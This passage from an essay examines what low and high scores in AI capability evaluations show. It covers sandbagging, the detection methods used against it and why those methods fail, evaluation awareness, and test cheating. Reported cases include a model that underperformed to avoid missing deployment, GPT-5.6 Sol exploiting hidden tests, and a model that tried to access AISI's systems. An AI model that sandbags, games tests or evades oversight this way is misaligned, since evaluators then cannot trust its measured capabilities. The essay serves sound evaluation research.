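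The ratio is enormous, but it depends on the assumption that a sandbagging model would choose which tasks to fail at random. If the model deliberately failed the longest tasks, the same pattern would be at least as probable under sandbagging as under the rival hypothesis, and the ratio would be 1 or lower. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which version of sandbagging to consider, so the evaluator has to reason about why a model would underperform and how. Defenders of explanatory inference describe this kind of reasoning.

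Van Fraassen's worry about missing explanations also applies here, in a different form. To calculate the probability of a low score from a capable model, the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of all the ways such a model could score badly. If she leaves one out, her total is too low and her ratio is too high. She can set aside some probability for explanations nobody has thought of, but even a small allowance sharply limits the ratio. If a capable model has a 5% chance of scoring badly for some unlisted reason, the ratio can't exceed 20. She has no formula for deciding whether 5% is the right allowance.

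Lipton thought that the two approaches could work together, because people can use explanatory considerations to estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. This seems right for capability evaluations, provided that the evaluator doesn't count the same explanatory virtue twice. Van Fraassen argued that someone who follows Bayes' rule and then gives the best explanation extra probability can end up accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

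Comparing probabilities is most useful where the evaluator can measure them. She can run the suite on models known to have the capability and on models known to lack it, and replace her guesses of 0.5 and 0.2 with observed rates. She can also have a second team repeat the elicitation and see how often the two teams' results disagree. She can't measure the probability that a new model is hiding what it can do, because there are hardly any past cases.

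## What a low score shows

The two ways of reasoning lead evaluators to handle a low score differently. An evaluator who relies on prediction tries to make sure before the test that her auxiliary assumptions hold, so that only a lack of capability could explain a failure. An evaluator who relies on explanation examines the results afterwards for evidence of what caused the failures. Researchers have tried both approaches to deal with weak tools, faulty tasks and sandbagging, and neither is always better.

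### A lower bound without an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A model that exploits a software flaw can do at least that much. A model that fails might succeed with better tools or further training, and nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has reached a model's best. (Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability has the same consequence.)

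One example is CyberSecEval 2, which tests a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, build a mathematical model of this kind of underestimate. They put danger on a single scale and estimate a model's level as the highest one that any test detects. They assume that a model always fails tests for levels above its true one, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the true level is y and the tests have sensitivity r(u) at each level u, the probability that the estimate is x or lower is

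F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

Suppose the sensitivity is the same at every level. If it is 2, the estimate falls at least one level short with probability 0.14. If it is 0.5, that probability rises to 0.61. Where evaluators have no tests at all, the sensitivity is zero, and a low estimate says nothing about whether the model has reached those levels. (These sensitivities are invented, and Bova and colleagues admit that real ones will usually be hard to measure.)

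A low score can be informative if the tests are sensitive enough. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure "does not on its own provide strong evidence" of inability, which leaves open whether it could when combined with well-supported assumptions about elicitation.

### When elicitation does bound risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, sets out what those assumptions would have to be. According to the post, the evaluation only has to bound how much harm the model could do in one particular deployment, where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, rather than everything the model could ever do. If scaffolding or training methods improve, the developer runs the evaluation again.

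For misuse by people, the developer needs a team that is better than likely attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but they think that current evaluations very probably don't meet the standard it sets, and that evaluators may not match the resources of a hostile state.

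A model acting on its own is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator found. Redwood Research describes two arguments a developer could make. The simpler one uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with every request. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, then argues that this training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely. Reluctance to do harm would probably show up throughout training if the developer included some dangerous tasks, so training should remove it. Training might not remove sandbagging, however, because it could occur only on a few important tasks that the training never covers.

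In the other argument, the developer fine-tunes the model on the dangerous task itself. She then has to show that a model that would sandbag on the test would also sandbag on the training examples, and that training would remove the sandbagging on those examples. Either claim can fail. For example, she might randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training may not remove the sandbagging.

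Training on human solutions can also make a model perform worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do, so teaching them to work like people might hurt their performance. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

### When the tools are to blame

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. It doesn't test a dangerous capability, but it has shown how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that presents the test to the model and carries out the model's moves.

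The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's makers reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces to see how the models got those scores. When OpenAI later examined attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%, it also found that the model spent a long time on each move and made little progress.

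The low score on ARC-AGI-3 was puzzling because the same model had finished games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

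This is a good example of explanatory inference, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. A developer has an obvious motive to find excuses for a low score, but if this explanation was right, the score should rise when the settings changed, and it did. Reading the transcripts wasn't enough to establish the cause, because a model that keeps losing its memory looks much like one that can't play.

In September 2026 the benchmark's makers tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

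| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the other. At maximum effort, changing only the harness changed the score by 36 points. ARC Prize doesn't regard the lower score as a mistake. The Standard harness compares models through the same simple interface, while the other shows what a model can do with features its developer built. The higher score is the relevant one for an inability argument, since an attacker with access to those features would use them.

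The table also shows a weakness in a common stopping rule. Goemans and colleagues suggest improving elicitation until further work brings little gain. With the Standard harness, the last two increases in effort added 4.5 and 3.4 points. An evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the model was near its limit and stopped. But small gains from one kind of improvement don't show that a different kind would also bring little.

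An evaluator who wants to predict what a model can do would try the developer's recommended settings as well as her own, to check whether her tools are limiting the model. Testing a second model with the same harness may not reveal this. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. Using any of the other models as a comparison would not have revealed a problem with the original setup.

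Mixing harnesses causes the opposite problem. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. An evaluator who took Sol's score as typical of models that can't play the games would make the same mistake.

### When the tasks are to blame

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems. The model reads a bug description and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems.

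OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older model, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Often the tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, a working fix failed unless it used a particular function name. In another, the tests covered three faults, but the description mentioned only one.

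The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and a best score of 80.9% would be very weak evidence of the models' limits. The true share of flawed problems could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. But the 59.4% rate shouldn't be applied to those, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model kept failing.

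OpenAI had tried to verify this assumption when it created the set in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit examined problems that a strong model had failed and found flaws the reviewers had missed. Running the official solution wouldn't have revealed these flaws either, because the tests came with that solution. A better check is to give an expert only what the model sees and see whether her solution passes.

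OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Of 731 tasks, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks. An evaluator who finds a faulty task therefore still has to work out whether it raised or lowered the score.

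These are public benchmarks that many people have studied. Dangerous-capability tests are often private, and fewer outsiders get a chance to find their faults.

### Removing sandbagging

Sandbagging may be harder to detect than broken tools or faulty tasks because the model might conceal it. To study this, researchers build models with a known hidden ability, usually by training a model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to measure the model's full ability and check whether an elicitation method has recovered all of it.

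*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning recovered those abilities, but a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity failed. Le and colleagues then developed a different internal adjustment that required no further training. In eleven password-locked models, it recovered 94 to 101% of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores.

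An adjustment fitted on school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that the models had been withholding. But the adjustment needed was different depending on whether the sandbagging came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model came to sandbag might therefore apply the wrong one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a tougher test, which researchers from AISI and two other organisations ran as a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a weaker model. Cedar did so on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag tasks. The other three were benign, though two had harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers and could compare the models with a small one that it knew to be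 honest.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said it was confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release.

In the next phase, the blue team could also train the models. It took one correct solution to a task from a stronger model, fine-tuned each suspect on it, and measured how much the suspect improved. Cedar's scores jumped, and the blue team correctly changed its verdict. It still got only two of the five models right, partly because it ran out of time to try this on capture-the-flag tasks. Later analysis showed that Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points with this training.

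A single correct solution restored both sandbaggers' full performance on the task it came from. But benign models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on science questions, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

To argue that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator usually only needs to remove any sandbagging, not detect it. If the model still scores badly after training that would have removed sandbagging, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging before. Training might also teach the model something new, but then the score overstates its original ability, which is the safer mistake. However, an evaluator who counted every gain from training as a hidden capability would restrict harmless models. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, and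 in a game of noughts and crosses against a predictable opponent, one demonstration taught most of the models a winning sequence of moves.

The method also needs correct solutions to the dangerous task. Training on other tasks didn't change Oak's capture-the-flag score, and the blue team wrongly took this as a sign that Oak wasn't sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply training examples of attacks that humans haven't discovered. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, because the latter might behave well during training and still sandbag elsewhere. Their study had one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, so they couldn't estimate how often any method would work.

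### Looking for traces of sandbagging

The blue team's early mistakes show how easy it is to over-interpret a score. One benign model, Yew, was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to do better and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules probably encouraged exaggeration, since the team could win only by giving each sandbagger a probability of at least 90%. Another benign model scored 49.9%, and an AI agent that read the transcripts suggested that it was aiming for 50% to avoid suspicion.

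Some traces of sandbagging are more objective. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to models' weights. Such changes should rarely help an honest model much, but they may raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever makes it underperform. They tried a range of noise strengths with five random patterns and divided each model's best score by its original score. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging models. A classifier that used only the ratio was about 96% accurate on models it hadn't seen.

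In one experiment, Mistral Large came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved only two-thirds of 30 problems, although nobody had told it to underperform. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30. The researchers picked the best of many runs, but luck is a poor explanation for the perfect scores. If every run had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the chance of even one perfect score in 500 runs would be about 0.3%.

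The method did much worse on Cedar and Oak. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the contest, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well. The team had previously seen ratios of about 2 in models that were merely following an instruction to underperform.

Another idea comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking an impairment. As *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as chance. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. Someone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform didn't score below chance.

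One of these models, Llama-3-8B, favoured certain answer positions instead. If the correct answers are evenly spread across positions, always choosing the same position scores 25%, the same as guessing, but produces a different pattern of answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes using that pattern as a warning sign, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal one.

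Asking models whether they are sandbagging doesn't seem reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B falsely implicated itself on 3 of 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on 6. Probes pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and double negatives caused false alarms in other models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

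### Models that recognise a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied models that underperformed after concluding that they were being tested. In nearly all cases, this conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with reasoning from a control condition restored the correct answers, which suggests that the reasoning caused the failures rather than merely accompanying them.

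An evaluator who relies on explanation should therefore read the model's written reasoning, at least while models still need to think in writing about whether to underperform. Cedar and Oak didn't need to think in writing, because they had been trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without such training, though they offer no strong assurance.

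Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't think of the strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood wrote in an undated post that models could barely manage this sort of deceptive reasoning. The first kind of evidence has since weakened, because by the end of 2025 frontier models could recognise some evaluations, imitate weaker models and scheme in artificial scenarios. Doing better on easy problems doesn't rule out sandbagging either, since Cedar copied a real weaker model and its mistakes looked natural.

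The post also describes a dilemma for sandbagging models, and the contest results fit it fairly well. Training is more likely to remove sandbagging that covers many tasks, while sandbagging on only a few tasks is easier to notice. Cedar escaped notice, but training it on one task usually improved its scores on others. Oak resisted training on other tasks, but the blue team had already estimated a 75% chance in the first phase that it was sandbagging on capture-the-flag.

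### When a low score is strong evidence

The two approaches seem to have different strengths. Looking back at failures worked better for faulty tasks, since the three experts who reviewed each problem in advance had missed many flaws. Against deliberate sandbagging, training the model first was safer than searching for traces afterwards. For weak tools, OpenAI needed a good guess about the cause and an experiment to confirm it.

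Suppose the evaluator with 20 network-attack tasks has tried the developer's recommended settings as well as her own, and an expert who saw only the task descriptions has solved nearly all of the tasks. The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on correct solutions to similar tasks that aren't in the suite. Its score rises from 4 to 6, still well short of the 10 she expected from a capable model, and it still fails mainly the tasks that take experts longest. This is strong evidence that the model can't take over a defended network. Undetected failures in the evaluation still cap the likelihood ratio, but these results raise the cap by making such failures less likely. If the score had risen to 12, she couldn't have relied on the original 4, even if she never found out whether the model had been sandbagging or had learned from the examples.

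An evaluator's conclusion from a low score is strongest for misuse by people with fewer resources than she has, and weaker for what the model might do on its own. It also applies only to the elicitation methods available at the time. She can repeat the evaluation when someone finds a better method. If the score then rises, the developer can add safeguards to a model kept on its servers, but if it has published the weights, nobody can take back the copies.

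## What a high score shows

A high score shows that a model can do at least the tasks it solved. It supports a conclusion about danger outside the test only if the model used the skill the test is meant to measure (construct validity) and that skill carries over to other conditions (transfer). In 2026, evaluators encountered problems with both.

### Claims about a test and claims about a capability

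*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about criteria from claims about constructs. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook. A construct is an abstract quality that an evaluator can't measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model would also do well on the textbook questions, because the techniques overlap. It is much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

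The same score can support one claim and not another. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen et al.).

An evaluator needs more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was tested. For a claim about more questions of the same kind, the test must cover the relevant cases and its results must hold in other settings. For a claim about a different criterion, the evaluator also needs evidence that test scores predict it. A claim about a construct, such as scientific reasoning, requires the most evidence. The parts of the test should fit together as the theory of the construct implies, and the scores should agree with other measures of the construct and not just reflect something else. For example, it is unclear whether a high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions,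 reflects scientific reasoning or memorised facts.

Suppose the evaluator with 20 network-attack tasks tests another model, which solves 14. This is good evidence that the model would solve most further tasks like these. To conclude that it could also take over a defended company network, she could show that models with high scores on her suite succeed against defended networks, without explaining why. This is predictive inference. Or she could argue that the score reflects a general skill at attacking networks, and that this skill would be enough, which is closer to explanatory inference. Salaudeen and colleagues don't use these names. They draw on the test theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen, who think a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be valid for that purpose even if people dispute what it measures.

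Both ways are difficult for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can't let models attack real companies to see which scores correspond to successful attacks. The second way needs a theory of how capabilities relate to each other and to performance, and Salaudeen and colleagues say AI evaluation mostly lacks one.

### Could a model without the capability pass?

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes that a benchmark fails if a system could satisfy it without having the mechanism behind the capability, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

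Kalaitzidis takes as his example a proposal to measure "autonomous learning" partly by counting how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with a person. He objects that a system could match the human number because of its earlier training, without the kind of learning from its surroundings that the proposal is meant to measure. He suggests cutting off feedback from the surroundings. If the system still learns as well, it wasn't relying on that feedback.

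The method needs a claim about how a system does something, but most claims about dangerous capabilities are only about whether it would succeed. If a model broke into a bank, the mechanism it used wouldn't matter to the bank. For these claims, it is better to check whether a model that would fail at the real attack could still pass the evaluation. Kalaitzidis also says that people should reject his framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well, so even a test of mechanisms has to be judged by how well it predicts behaviour.

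Even a small chance that a suite contains a shortcut can greatly weaken the evidence from a high score. Suppose a score of 10 or more counts as a pass. With the earlier success rates of 0.5 per task for capable models and 0.2 for others, a capable model passes with probability 0.59 and an incapable one with probability 0.0026, so a capable model is about 227 times as likely to pass. If there is a 10% chance that the suite contains a shortcut that lets any model pass, such as leaked solutions, the probabilities become 0.63 and 0.10, and the ratio falls to about 6. Reducing the chance of a shortcut to 1% raises the ratio to 47. Shortcuts limit what a high score can show, much as failed elicitation limits what a low score can show.

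Even if a model can't use shortcuts to score well, its skill may not transfer to real attacks. A model might break into machines skilfully but so noisily that any competent defender would stop it. If none of the 20 tasks has a defender, this model should do as well on them as one that could take over a defended network. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for any score, so even a high score isn't evidence of which kind of model was tested.

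### When the answers were in the training data

A high score may reflect contamination rather than capability. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It is difficult to rule out because removing exact copies leaves behind paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, damaged test questions to try to detect whether a model had been trained on them. One copy of the model, the router, passes on a question, and another copy answers from what the router wrote. In the clean condition, a single router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy conditions, between one and nine routers each delete some of the information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy gets all their versions together. A model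 that works out its answers should do no better with damaged questions than with clean ones. But if it was trained on the material, several damaged versions might together contain enough cues to bring out a stored answer.

Song and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 questions. With eight noisy routers, 10 of the 12 scored higher than in the clean condition, and one model gained as much as 26 percentage points in one noisy setting. They conclude that contamination is the more plausible explanation.

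This is an explanatory inference, and a strong rival explanation remains. The clean condition always used one router, while the noisy ones used up to nine, so models in the noisy conditions could also see extra versions of the question. Together, nine incomplete versions may contain all the information in the original, and several wordings of a problem may help a model that has never seen it before. Song and colleagues expect this benefit to be small because the clean router already passes on nearly everything. But the only like-for-like comparison is between one noisy router and one clean one, and there the damage did more harm than good. Across all the models, it turned 150 right answers into wrong ones and 112 wrong answers into right ones, and only 5 of the 12 models gained. Nine clean routers would have been a fairer baseline. With 100 questions, chance also matters. If the two conditions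 were equally good, 10 or more of the 12 models would beat the baseline about 2% of the time in any one setting, and the researchers tried nine settings.

The evaluator can make a simpler prediction. If her model really solves about 70% of tasks like hers, it should solve about seven of ten new ones that she writes after its training ended. The chance of it solving two or fewer is only about 1 in 600. A score that low would point to contamination, unless the new tasks are harder. She can check whether they are by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before she wrote either. If the older model does equally well on both, difficulty doesn't explain the newer model's low score.

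A model can still be dangerous when its high score comes from contamination. A model that has memorised a published attack may fail on new software, but it can still use the attack against anyone who hasn't installed the patch.

### Three measurements of one model

Models can also take shortcuts during the test itself. In June 2026 this left METR without a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

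METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the model's results (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, so estimates for the strongest models depend on a few long tasks.

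METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It counts as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these runs:

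| Treatment of runs with cheating | What this assumes | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | The model couldn't have solved the task honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | The model would have done about as well as in its honest runs on similar tasks | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | The model could have solved the task honestly, or cheating is just as good | Over 270 hours | Not given |

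METR gives the numbers, but the middle column is an interpretation. The first treatment is METR's usual one. The second removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why its interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Sol's rank also depends on which treatment is used. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

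METR couldn't score the runs without first explaining why the model cheated. A model that cheats only when it is stuck probably belongs near the lowest estimate, while one that cheats because it's quicker could belong much higher. Evaluators can find out which explanation applies by closing the loophole and running the task again. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model passed again in one case and failed in the other, so neither explanation fits every case.

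Treating cheating as failure is sensible for a leaderboard, but it could understate a dangerous capability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which can overstate the capability.

METR still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence that a particular model follows it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend in AISI's cyber tests.

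Other models have tried to cheat, as Sol did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat on some cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less.

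Asking the models didn't reliably reveal cheating. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to spot cheating, which could decline as models improve.

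In one AISI evaluation, a setup error made a task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem until it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Evaluators could also include impossible tasks on purpose, in a secure environment. A model that passes one must have found a shortcut, so evaluators could use the pass rate on these tasks to estimate how often a model can pass without the intended skill.

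### An attack on a network without defenders

AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, is a better case for transfer because nobody disputes that the model did the work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which are grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

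In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. (The improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.)

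AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone has given it access to the network. These qualifications match the test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In the terms of Salaudeen and colleagues, AISI keeps its claim close to the criterion it measured.

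A rough calculation shows how much the missing defenders could matter. Suppose that each of the 32 steps has the same chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack, and that a model would otherwise finish 30% of the time. If the chance is 1% per step, the model finishes about 22% of the time. At 5% this drops to 6%, and at 10% to 1%. These per-step chances are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from the results because the model had no reason to avoid detection. If told to avoid it, the model might make far fewer mistakes, or it might take so many precautions that it never finishes.

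The test may understate what Mythos Preview can do. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI expects that a higher limit would improve its results.

Tests that restore the missing features one at a time give better evidence about transfer. AISI has run several models against a staging copy of its own systems, with the same defences and detection as the live version, and reports that all of them found flaws worth patching. This supports the claim that the ability to find flaws transfers to real systems, but an attacker also has to exploit those flaws without being stopped. The hardened network that the GPT-6 Astra models later took over was closer still to a real target, though nobody was responding to the intrusion there either. The less a model's success rate falls when AISI adds live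 defenders, the better a guide the earlier scores will have been.

New tests are also needed because the old ones are becoming too easy. In AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, even with a small budget. Scores near 100% can't show how much more a model can do or distinguish it from a stronger one.

### A high score and no measured uplift

In biology, whether a high score transfers to the real world usually depends on the people using the model. The threat is someone who learns to do laboratory work with its help, so researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it.

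*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

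Models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, and the researchers chose the models for the study partly for their scores on such benchmarks. But only 4 of the 77 people who had access to language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who did not (6.6%).

So few people finished that the result is compatible with very different effects. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, help from a model would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a serious increase. The result is only about 2.6 times as probable if models make no difference as it is if they double people's chances, when each hypothesis is paired with the underlying completion rate that best fits the result.

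Partial progress suggests a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference wasn't quite statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis that they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper end, but they come from different calculations.)

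*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a trial of cyber-attacks. Half of the 157 participants had access to models from 2025. Access mostly had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole attack, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technically trained participants. Novices benefited most at the beginning, as in the biology trial. Unlike in that trial, the models refused some requests from half of the participants who had access.

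Someone who relies on prediction would treat the biology trial as a failed prediction. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the participants with models and 18.8% of those without would complete the core tasks. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. Both were badly wrong about the participants with models, but mistaken beliefs about AI can't explain why they were also wrong about those without. At least one auxiliary assumption, about how hard the tasks were, must have been false. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, so it also isn't a severe test of the claim that models give no uplift.

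Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models with high benchmark scores produced no measured uplift in the trial. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that participants may have been poor at getting help from the models, in which case the trial understates what better-trained novices could do. Four in ten never uploaded an image for analysis. However, participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so the second explanation has to involve how skillfully people used the models, not just how much.

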